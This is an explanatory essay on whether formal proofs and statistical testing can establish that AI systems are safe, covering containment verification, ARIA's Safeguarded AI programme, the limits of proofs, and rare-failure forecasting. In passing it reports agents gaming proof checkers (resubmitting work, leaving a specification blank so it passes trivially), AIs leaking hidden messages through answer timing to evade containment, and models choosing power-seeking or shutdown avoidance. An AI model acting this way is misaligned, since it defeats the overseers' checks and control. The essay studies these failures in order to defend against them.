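Verification tools avoid most of this work by calculating a range for each unit. Suppose the input is between 0 and 1, two units each pass it on unchanged, and the network outputs the difference between them. The output is always 0. But a tool that tracks only the range of each unit has no record that the two are equal, so it calculates that the difference is between −1 and 1. This range is correct, but too wide to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5. The tool can then split the input range in half and repeat the calculation for each half. The calculated difference is now at most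 0.5 in both, which completes the proof. A large network may need an enormous number of such splits.

An annual contest called VNN-COMP compares these tools. Each tool receives a network, a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and must prove the condition holds or find an input that breaks it before time runs out. One regular test uses small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. The contest has also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. A tool called α,β-CROWN, which relies on calculating ranges and splitting cases, won every year from 2021 to 2024.

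Size is one obstacle to proving a language model safe. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 1,200 times as many as VGG-16. Another obstacle is that the result for an image classifier covers small changes to one picture, while people would want to know how a language model behaves in any conversation. They would also have to express a condition such as "does not deceive the user" as a limit on the model's outputs.

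For neural networks that control machines, Ammann hopes to go further by using *certificates*. A certificate is a mathematical object that guarantees some property and is much easier to check than to find. For example, we can be sure that a ball rolling in a bowl won't climb out if its energy never increases and is too low to carry it over the rim. Researchers can train a second neural network to find a quantity that plays the role of energy for a complicated controller, and then check that this quantity behaves as required. The method still requires a mathematical model of the system being controlled, and a power supply is easier to model than a conversation.

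*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises the views of more than 100 participants at a conference on AI safety research. It concludes that current methods cannot provide strong assurances about how the most advanced AI systems will behave. It still describes formal proof as promising for code that an AI writes, and for the software that surrounds and contains an AI.

### Proving that the software around an AI will hold

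*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes up the last of these possibilities. An AI agent, an AI that carries out tasks for someone, usually acts through ordinary software. For instance, when the AI asks to read a file, the software opens it or refuses. The paper's proof is about this software and assumes nothing about the AI's intentions. In its model, the AI may ask for any action on a fixed list, in any order.

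The safety rule is a condition on four things: the state of the software before a step, the action the AI requests, the effect on the outside world, and the state afterwards. The theorem is that every effect obeys the rule if two things have been proved. First, there is a simplified model of the software in which no sequence of requests can break the rule. Second, each step of the detailed program matches a step of the simplified model in a way that preserves the rule. The proof is then by induction on the steps, as with the heater, and the AI has the same role as the neural network that decides when to heat the water.

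To apply the theorem to software in use, people must also assume that the AI can affect the outside world only through that software. If the AI can get around it through a fault in the operating system or the hardware, the theorem doesn't cover what the AI does that way. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend combining their method with other forms of isolation. Anyone relying on the proof must also trust the programs that check it and translate the verified code into a form that runs.

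The test case for the method was PocketFlow, a very small framework for building AI agents. The verified version allows only four kinds of action. An agent can read files only in a chosen folder, use only approved tools, and take a limited number of steps. If the allowed actions had included a command that can run any program, the proof would have guaranteed very little.

Moon and Varshney emphasise that the guarantee doesn't weaken as AIs become more capable. This is true of the theorem, but a more capable AI may be better at finding faults the theorem doesn't cover. It could also do harm through permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to send messages can send a dishonest one, and Moon and Varshney accept that their method can't rule this out.

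### Proofs written by AI

Much of the cost of seL4 was skilled human labour. AI could reduce this cost, and a proof is relatively safe to request from an AI because a small, trusted program can check it. A proof checker also gives the same answer every time, so an AI gains nothing by resubmitting unchanged work, a tactic some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with ARIA, the British research agency that employed him, Dalrymple says he expects an AI to have more trouble cheating a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case.

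Moon and Varshney had AI models write the formal description of PocketFlow and the proofs about it. They did this four times, for two small agents built with PocketFlow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million *tokens*, the fragments of text that language models read and write. The checker accepted all the final proofs, taking at most 2.5 seconds for each part of the program.

An AI can also satisfy a checker by proving too little. In one version of the experiment, the AI could see the program's code while it wrote the safety condition. The standard form for these conditions didn't suit one of the agents, and the AI left the relevant entry blank. The condition was then trivially true, just as it is true that every file in an empty folder is harmless. It passed all three automatic checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch bad specifications.

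In a larger example, Google DeepMind used an AI system called AlphaProof Code to prove important security properties of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. The project took four weeks. When the researchers gave the system older versions with known faults, it found the faults and couldn't complete the proof. The work covered only parts of the protocol, people reviewed it at key stages, and the Signal Foundation's earlier proofs had made it faster.

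These results suggest that AI can now do much of the labour, but they don't show how much cheaper a proof like seL4's has become. Google DeepMind didn't disclose the cost of its project, and Moon and Varshney counted tokens instead of hours of human work. AI is also making software much faster to write. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, without human help, rebuilt a 16,000-line program, nearly twice the size of seL4's C code. The job would have taken a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Proofs could therefore become much cheaper and still cover a shrinking share of the world's software.

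### The course of ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. It grew out of *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), which proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. The programme began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its director. He wanted to show that AI could do valuable work behind a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's output through only with a mathematical guarantee. He hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind such a gatekeeper.

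In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* announced that nine British teams would work on applications. One Oxford team planned to use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. Grid operators had avoided this kind of AI because nobody could guarantee that it was safe.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million it had set aside to tools for writing and checking proofs. It did so because general-purpose models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities.

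ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids, and turned to cybersecurity. An earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, added in May 2026 that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the time available. She now wanted to make society more resilient by using AI to prove that important software is secure.

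ARIA changed course mainly because AI was advancing quickly and agreement looked unlikely, so these changes don't show that gatekeepers are technically impossible. But the programme, which began as a way to guarantee that powerful AI would be safe to use, now has a more modest aim, which is largely to protect other systems in a world where powerful AI is already in use.

In August 2026, ARIA moved the programme's research area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without cutting any active funding. The programme should run until the end of 2027. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team will then attack each verified system, which is sensible because a proof covers only the kinds of attack its assumptions allow for.

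## What a proof leaves unproved

The proof about the heater shows that the water never passes 100 degrees, given its assumptions, but the heater could still hurt someone. Water at 60 degrees scalds, and the specification doesn't cover scalding. The thermometer might be wrong by 5 degrees. Somebody might pour hot oil into the tank, and the world model doesn't include that possibility. The engineer might have made an algebra mistake. Proofs about AI have the same weaknesses, and researchers disagree about how much anyone can reduce them.

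### A specification that says too little

In the 2010 essay that IEET carried, Goertzel accepted that researchers might one day prove that an AI with a certain design will always achieve some goal *G*. But he doubted that anyone could turn the everyday idea of safety into a mathematically precise *G*. People grasp human values mostly through experience and empathy, and can't write them all down as rules. If *G* is wrong, a valid proof that the AI will achieve it doesn't show that the AI is safe.

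Much narrower specifications can also go wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians and might correctly prove a weaker statement than its user intended. Suppose a mathematician needs to know that *x* + 1/*x* is at least 2 for every positive number, but the tool proves it only for positive whole numbers. A proof checker would accept the result because the proof is valid. Ordinary software has the same problem. A payment system that pays each bill twice would meet a specification that requires it to carry out every request but omits the condition that it do so at most once. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* uses this "at most once" condition as an example.

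*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers this and other objections to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which Ammann had worked on. She suggests that engineers would list the states a particular system must stay out of, such as a dangerous voltage on a power grid, rather than specify human values. AI tools could search a draft of the list for surprising consequences, and anyone could read and criticise the result, which is harder to do with values that a network has learned in training.

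Engineers can also avoid specifying good behaviour by proving only that a simple backup could always take over in time. Suppose an AI drives a car at up to 20 metres per second, and the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The car then needs at most 40 metres to stop. If a monitor checks the road once a second, the car may travel another 20 metres before the next check, so the monitor must apply the brakes whenever it sees less than 60 metres of clear road. Engineers can prove that the monitor and the brakes work this way without defining good driving.

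This works for dangers that people can describe as a region to stay out of, but not for deception or manipulation. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open-ended for her approach to make a chatbot safe. Goertzel's objection is therefore strong against a proof that an AI is friendly, which was the aim in the 2012 thread, but much weaker against a proof about a power grid.

### False world models

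In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while AI does its harm in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of faults in its own code. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, or what would happen if a transistor broke. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce a 50% risk of failure to about 40%.

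Dickson's harder example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to someone, he argues, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of the body. When scientists at Google mapped one millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

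Ammann replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. The heater's proof required only that the water never warm by more than 3 degrees each minute, not the exact amount. Such a model is a *sound over-approximation*, meaning it allows for everything that could happen, and perhaps for some things that couldn't. For viruses, she suggests modelling how each viral protein interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

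This would take far less work than simulating a body, but it may still not be feasible. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proofs about DNA would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann's test also covers only viruses, and a model with very cautious assumptions about one route to harm can still omit another. Cholera bacteria, for example, make people ill without entering their cells.

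Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the original proposal with Dalrymple, suggests a simpler solution in a comment on Ammann's reply. A biosafety board would draw up a list of safe sequences, and the proof would only need to show that the machine never makes anything else. This avoids simulating anybody's body, because the board would judge which sequences are safe. Dickson also asks how people would know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with no hidden back door or faulty circuit, and Omohundro's solution doesn't answer this. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, and accepts that people would also need to trust the hardware.

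Omohundro also defends approximate models in general. Engineers rely on them to build bridges that stand for centuries, and an AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows the engineers' rules. Another participant in the discussion objected that these rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Someone else asked how anyone would prove that a ship won't lose power and hit a bridge, as happened in Baltimore in 2024. A proof from basic physics would be impossibly large, while a proof from a circuit diagram would be trivial because the power supply on a diagram never fails. Omohundro agreed that people can't prevent all physical failures, and said they should aim to limit how likely and how damaging failures are.

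To guard against errors in the model, Ammann would add the monitor and backup system that Dalrymple and colleagues had recommended. Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that led to the proposal, likes the monitor but replied that it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. This seems wrong, since the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. His stronger complaint is that advocates describe the method as suited to closed, well-understood systems when they argue that it is feasible, but as necessary for advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. A verified power grid would be valuable, but it wouldn't make a general-purpose AI safe.

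### Attacks from outside the model

A proof can also be right about everything in its model and fail because of something the model omits. MIRI's 2013 article *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* gives an example from encryption. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption method could also find the prime factors of a very large number. People called the method "provably secure", although nobody has proved that finding such factors is hard.

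In Rabin's method, the sender treats the message as a number, squares it, and transmits only the remainder after dividing by a public number *n*. Anyone who knows the two secret primes that multiply to give *n* can recover the message. The cryptographer Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the owner of the secret primes into decrypting something the attacker had chosen.

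A toy version with *n* = 77 shows how. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, divides by 77 to get a remainder of 23, and asks the owner to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder (10, 32, 45 and 67), and the owner can't tell which one the attacker picked. Suppose the owner answers 45. Since 45² and 10² leave the same remainder, 77 divides their difference, which is (45 − 10) × (45 + 10), or 35 × 55. The attacker then computes the largest number that divides both 35 and 77, which is quick even for enormous numbers, and gets 7. This is one of the secret primes, so the attacker can now read every message.

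Rabin's theorem was still true. It covered attackers who only intercept messages, while Rivest's attacker could also ask for decryptions. MIRI adds that other attackers have used a system's error messages or measured how much power a computer draws while it decrypts.

The same difficulty arises when people try to contain an AI. Ammann considers an AI that hides messages in its answers, and suggests demanding a proof that each answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, so each reply carries at most one bit of information. But a commenter pointed out that the AI might also send messages by varying how long it takes to reply.

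Cryptographers dealt with attacks like Rivest's by writing stronger definitions of security, which let the attacker ask for decryptions, and proving new methods secure under them. They improved the assumptions of their proofs by trial and error, which they could do because people survive broken encryption. If an AI's escape would be unrecoverable, people must find the missing assumptions beforehand. That is a good reason to have a team attack verified software, as ARIA plans to do.

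### Mistakes in proofs and tools

Some published proofs are wrong. MIRI describes a kind of digital signature that cryptographers proposed in 2007 with a proof that it was secure. Two years later, another group showed how to break it, and the four-page proof of one theorem turned out to contain an error nobody had noticed.

Checking a proof by computer greatly reduces the risk that it contains an error. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a safety argument of about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of containing one. At the same rate per line, the seL4 proof, which has some 200,000 lines, would have only about two chances in a billion of being free of errors. But a machine checks every line by the same rules, so if the logical system is consistent, a proof of ten thousand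 steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a 2005 comment quoted by MIRI. The checker itself may still have a fault, but running the proof through several checkers written by different teams can reduce this risk.

Verified software can still have bugs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three programs with machine-checked proofs, each of which runs on several computers at once. Through code review and testing, they found 16 bugs, many serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results.

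On a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted the paper's explanation that the verified parts relied on assumptions that didn't hold. Faria (2017) replied with a more favourable passage. The bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools, and the unverified code that connects a verified program to the rest of the computer. Fonseca and colleagues found none in the verified protocols after more than eight months of searching, whereas unverified systems have had many such bugs. Jones answered that the fair comparison is with software that developers have checked in some other way at the same cost. That is a good objection, because developers could also do a lot of testing in twenty person-years.

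Programmers may also prove a design correct and then make mistakes when they turn it into code. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* warns of this in Raft, a protocol that keeps several computers in agreement. Antithesis sells testing tools, so it has an interest in the warning, but it also thinks programmers would produce vastly more bugs if they started without a formal specification.

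### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that mathematics rules out a proof of AI safety. They often cite a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the word "fire". According to the theorem, no single procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

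To see why, suppose we had such a procedure for "fire". We could take any program, suppress everything it prints, and add a last instruction to print "fire". The altered program prints "fire" if and only if the original finishes. We could therefore use the procedure to find out whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so ours can't exist.

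Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can take any AI and always decide correctly whether it is safe. It doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, or a checker that sometimes gives no verdict. Omohundro replies to critics that he doesn't need to judge arbitrary software, because engineers can design a system whose safety is easy to prove. For example, they can guarantee that a program finishes by making it stop after a thousand steps. A gatekeeper can also reject every program that comes without a proof, though this will exclude some safe ones.

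This is a good reply for a small gatekeeper or an operating-system kernel. It helps less with a large neural network, which developers train to be capable rather than easy to verify. The main obstacle there is the huge number of cases to check, not Rice's theorem. A network of fixed size performs a limited number of calculations for each piece of text it produces, so a computer could in principle check every case. Goertzel suspected a trade-off between capability and provability. He had sketched an AI design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

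### Does every safe system have a proof?

Omohundro also claims that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. He bases this on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem. Under that theorem, a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical world where those axioms are true.

The theorem is correct, but the claim doesn't follow from it, because a system can be safe in our world even if the axioms also allow worlds in which it fails. Suppose the heater has an excellent thermometer, but the engineer leaves its accuracy out of the axioms. The heater is safe, but the engineer can't prove it, because the remaining axioms allow a thermometer that is wrong by 50 degrees.

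Adding more true axioms helps, but it can't always be enough. Suppose one set of true axioms, which a computer can list, were enough to prove the safety of every safe program. To judge any program, we could run it while searching through all possible proofs from those axioms. If the program were unsafe, we would eventually see it do something forbidden. If it were safe, we would eventually find the proof. This procedure would decide safety for every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. Some safe programs must therefore have no such proof.

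One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "fire" if it finds one. Mathematicians almost universally expect it to search forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which Levine presents as a special case of a later result, those axioms can prove their own consistency, and therefore that the program will never print "fire", only if they are inconsistent.

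If a system has a finite number of states and follows known rules, any true safety property can in principle be proved, because a computer could check every state. But the proof may be much too long for anyone to produce, so a failed search for one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

### The risk that remains

If a proof puts the risk of a catastrophe at zero, the real risk still depends on how likely the proof and its assumptions are to be wrong. Ord and colleagues express this in a formula:

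P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

*X* means that the catastrophe happens, and *A* means that the argument for safety is sound, including its assumptions. The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a proof puts the risk at zero if it is sound, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is unsound, and the risk in that case is 10%. Then

P(*X*) = 0 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

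which is 1 in 10,000. All of it comes from the possibility that the proof is unsound, so making the proof's conclusion any stronger wouldn't help.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a rough guide, since a machine-checked proof is very different from a medical paper, and some flawed papers are never retracted.

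Estimating the possible flaws separately is more informative. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A proof about AI also needs the right specification. As an invented example, suppose the specification has a 90% chance of capturing what people need. If so, the world model and the theory behind it have a 95% chance of being adequate, and the proof then has a 99.99% chance of being free of errors. The whole argument has about an 85.5% chance of being sound. With the same 10% risk of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, the overall risk is about 1.45%. A perfect proof checker would barely change this figure, but raising the specification's chance to 99% would reduce it to about 0.6%.

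### Two calculations about nuclear tests

Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could make nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the whole atmosphere. They calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

If this argument was sound, the risk was practically zero, and any serious risk came from the chance of a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious mistake was 1 in 1,000 and the chance of ignition given such a mistake was 1%. The risk was then 1 in 100,000. With more than two billion people alive, this was as bad in expectation as killing over 20,000 of them. The atmosphere didn't ignite, but this alone doesn't show that the physicists had been careful enough.

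Such a mistake occurred in a later test, Castle Bravo, in March 1954. American weapons designers expected the device to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and irradiated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one fisherman died. The designers' mistake did not involve new physics, the kind of change that Goertzel worried might invalidate a proof.

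Castle Bravo shows that experts can overlook an important reaction even when lives depend on their answer, though it doesn't show that the earlier calculation was poor. Whether such an error leads to disaster depends partly on the safety margin. For example, if the controller switches the heater off at 90 degrees instead of 96, the thermometer can be wrong by 7 degrees without the water passing 100. The wider margin makes the proof's assumptions more likely to hold, and it makes harm less likely if one of them is slightly wrong.

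### What a proof is worth

A proof can be very valuable without being a guarantee. Suppose the risk is 10% both without a proof and with an unsound one. A proof with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound then reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000, while one with a 1 in 10 chance reduces it only by a factor of ten. We should expect the larger benefit from proofs of narrow claims whose assumptions people can check, such as that some software permits only four kinds of action. A proof that an AI will never harm anyone would depend on a much more doubtful specification and world model.

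Any flaw in a proof also affects every run that relies on it. Suppose a proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and 100 runs rely on it, each with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is unsound. An unsound proof would then almost certainly lead to a catastrophe, so the total risk is close to 1 in 1,000. This is ten times the risk of a single run, but about a tenth of what it would be if each run relied on a separate proof with its own 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound.

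MIRI concluded in a 2013 article that an AI might work if people have proved it correct, and definitely won't if they haven't. The first claim fits the evidence, but the article doesn't support the second. Omohundro gives a better argument for a claim close to the second, which is that a powerful AI is likely to find any weakness in the systems around it and testers can't try every attack. This is a strong reason to verify the software used to confine an AI, but it doesn't establish that an AI without a proof of correctness would have harmful goals.

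People can reduce the remaining risk by adding arguments that don't depend on the same assumptions. Ord and colleagues describe how physicists did this when they assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a dangerous black hole. The physicists argued that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes without doing any harm. And if that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. A proof about an AI's gatekeeper and a test of the AI's behaviour could support each other in the same way, but only if no single mistake could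 undermine both.

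## What a run of successful tests shows

A test of an AI's behaviour can support or replace a proof only if a good result is evidence of how the AI will behave later. Suppose developers test an AI thousands of times and it never fails. We can calculate what this record establishes if the tests resemble later use and the AI behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Even then, the record is less reassuring than most people expect.

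### How low a failure rate can tests establish?

If an AI fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate makes such a record unlikely. To find the highest rate that we can't yet dismiss, we can ask when the record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to e^(−*np*). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *np* ≈ 3, because e⁻³ is about 0.05, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of runs of *n* tests.

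For example, 30,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 1 failure in 10,000 uses. If people use the AI 10 million times a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The real number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests alone don't rule out 1,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developers would need 30 million clean tests, which is equal to three days of use.

One failure among the 30,000 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. The developers would presumably repair the fault, but they couldn't discard the failure and keep the other 29,999 results, because the repair might have added a new fault.

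### Why testing can't show ultra-high reliability

Some machines need failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that only just met this standard would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

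Fixing bugs as tests reveal them doesn't shorten the testing enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, used data from an earlier experiment in which programmers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first stage and on less than 0.1% at the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the standard for the flight computer, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the equivalent figure was between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

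These waits are so long because common faults tend to appear first, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters on one computer, but it would appear about once a day across 1.8 million running copies.

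Littlewood and Strigini also ask how long a system that has never failed will continue to work. They start from ignorance, treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible before testing begins. For *n* separate tests, this is a uniform prior on *p*, and the chance that the next *m* uses will all go well is

(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)

If *m* equals *n*, this probability is just over one half, so a run of clean tests gives only about an even chance of another clean run of the same length. After 30,000 clean tests, the chance of getting through a day of 10 million uses without a failure is about 0.3%.

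This seems too pessimistic for a well-designed system, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that total ignorance is unrealistic. They therefore calculate what an engineer must believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must already have given it a 46% chance of lasting that long. The tests raise that figure only to 50%, so nearly all the confidence has to come from something other than the tests.

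A proof is one possible source of assurance. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of none where proofs already did. The seL4 kernel is a much better candidate than anything available then, although its proof depends on assumptions about hardware and unverified code.

Developers can also have several teams write the same program separately and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, at least two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some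 inputs are difficult for every team, so one version's failure makes another's more likely. We should expect the same problem when developers use one language model to check another, particularly if both were trained on similar text.

Engineers have mostly responded by accepting these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that such reliability isn't needed. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for instance, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms.

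AI developers can test thousands of copies of a model cheaply and at the same time, an advantage that engineers of flight computers lack. This makes moderate targets much easier to reach. But people also use thousands of copies at the same time, so the number of tests still has to grow with the number of uses.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only whether each test failed, not how close it came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use both in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that it refuses once may still produce a harmful output on the thousandth attempt. For each prompt, Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output, which they call the *elicitation probability*.

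Most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger sample will usually contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability rises in a regular pattern as the sample grows. If *Q* is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt we expect to find among *n*, then −log *Q* shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

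The invented figures below show how quickly this can add up. The first two rows represent measurements, and the last two are forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

In this example, −log *Q* shrinks by a third at each step. A developer who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, but could still forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts would cause a failure about once in 60 attempts.

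Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten highest values in a small sample and compared the forecast with a larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases involving dangerous chemical or biological information. An error of that size would be unacceptable for a flight computer, but it is much better than no estimate. The forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, and an underestimate could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

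Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. They asked it multiple-choice questions while varying the standing instructions that tell it what job it is doing. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. They acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in a real job.

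Later work tries to estimate rare failures with fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that tracks a model's answers as they develop and puts more effort into those that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that splits one rare event into a series of more common steps. If a failure requires six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, we can estimate each step's probability from a modest sample and multiply the results to get 1 in a million. The paper also proposes a way of scoring estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

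All these methods require developers to know which failure they are looking for. Statisticians can estimate the chance of a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet with a method they also use to estimate how many animal species remain undiscovered. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably more to find. The classic *Good-Turing* estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. For example, if 10,000 test sessions produce 20 kinds of failure that each occur once, the next session has about a 0.2% chance of producing a new kind.

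A developer who calculates such a bound after every session and stops at the first reassuring result may have stopped at a lucky moment. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding sessions, it was also tighter than simpler alternatives. The bound covers only how often new kinds of failure will occur, not how bad they will be. A 0.1% chance of a new kind of failure is harmless if the failure is a typing error, but not if it is unrecoverable.

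### When single tests stand in for a long task

Developers often want to know whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with many steps. Complete successes are rare, so developers may start the agent at the beginning of each step and see whether it can complete that step. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) ask what developers can conclude if the agent fails every time.

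Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails ten tests at each of them. If the steps are equally difficult, these 40 failures give a 97.5% upper bound of about 8.8% on the agent's chance of passing a step. The chance of passing all four is then at most about 1 in 16,600.

The risk in real use depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it can make 169 attempts at individual steps before its chance of finishing the whole task could exceed 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the limit falls to ten attempts. The same test record can therefore support a much stronger safety claim when failures erase the agent's progress than when they don't.

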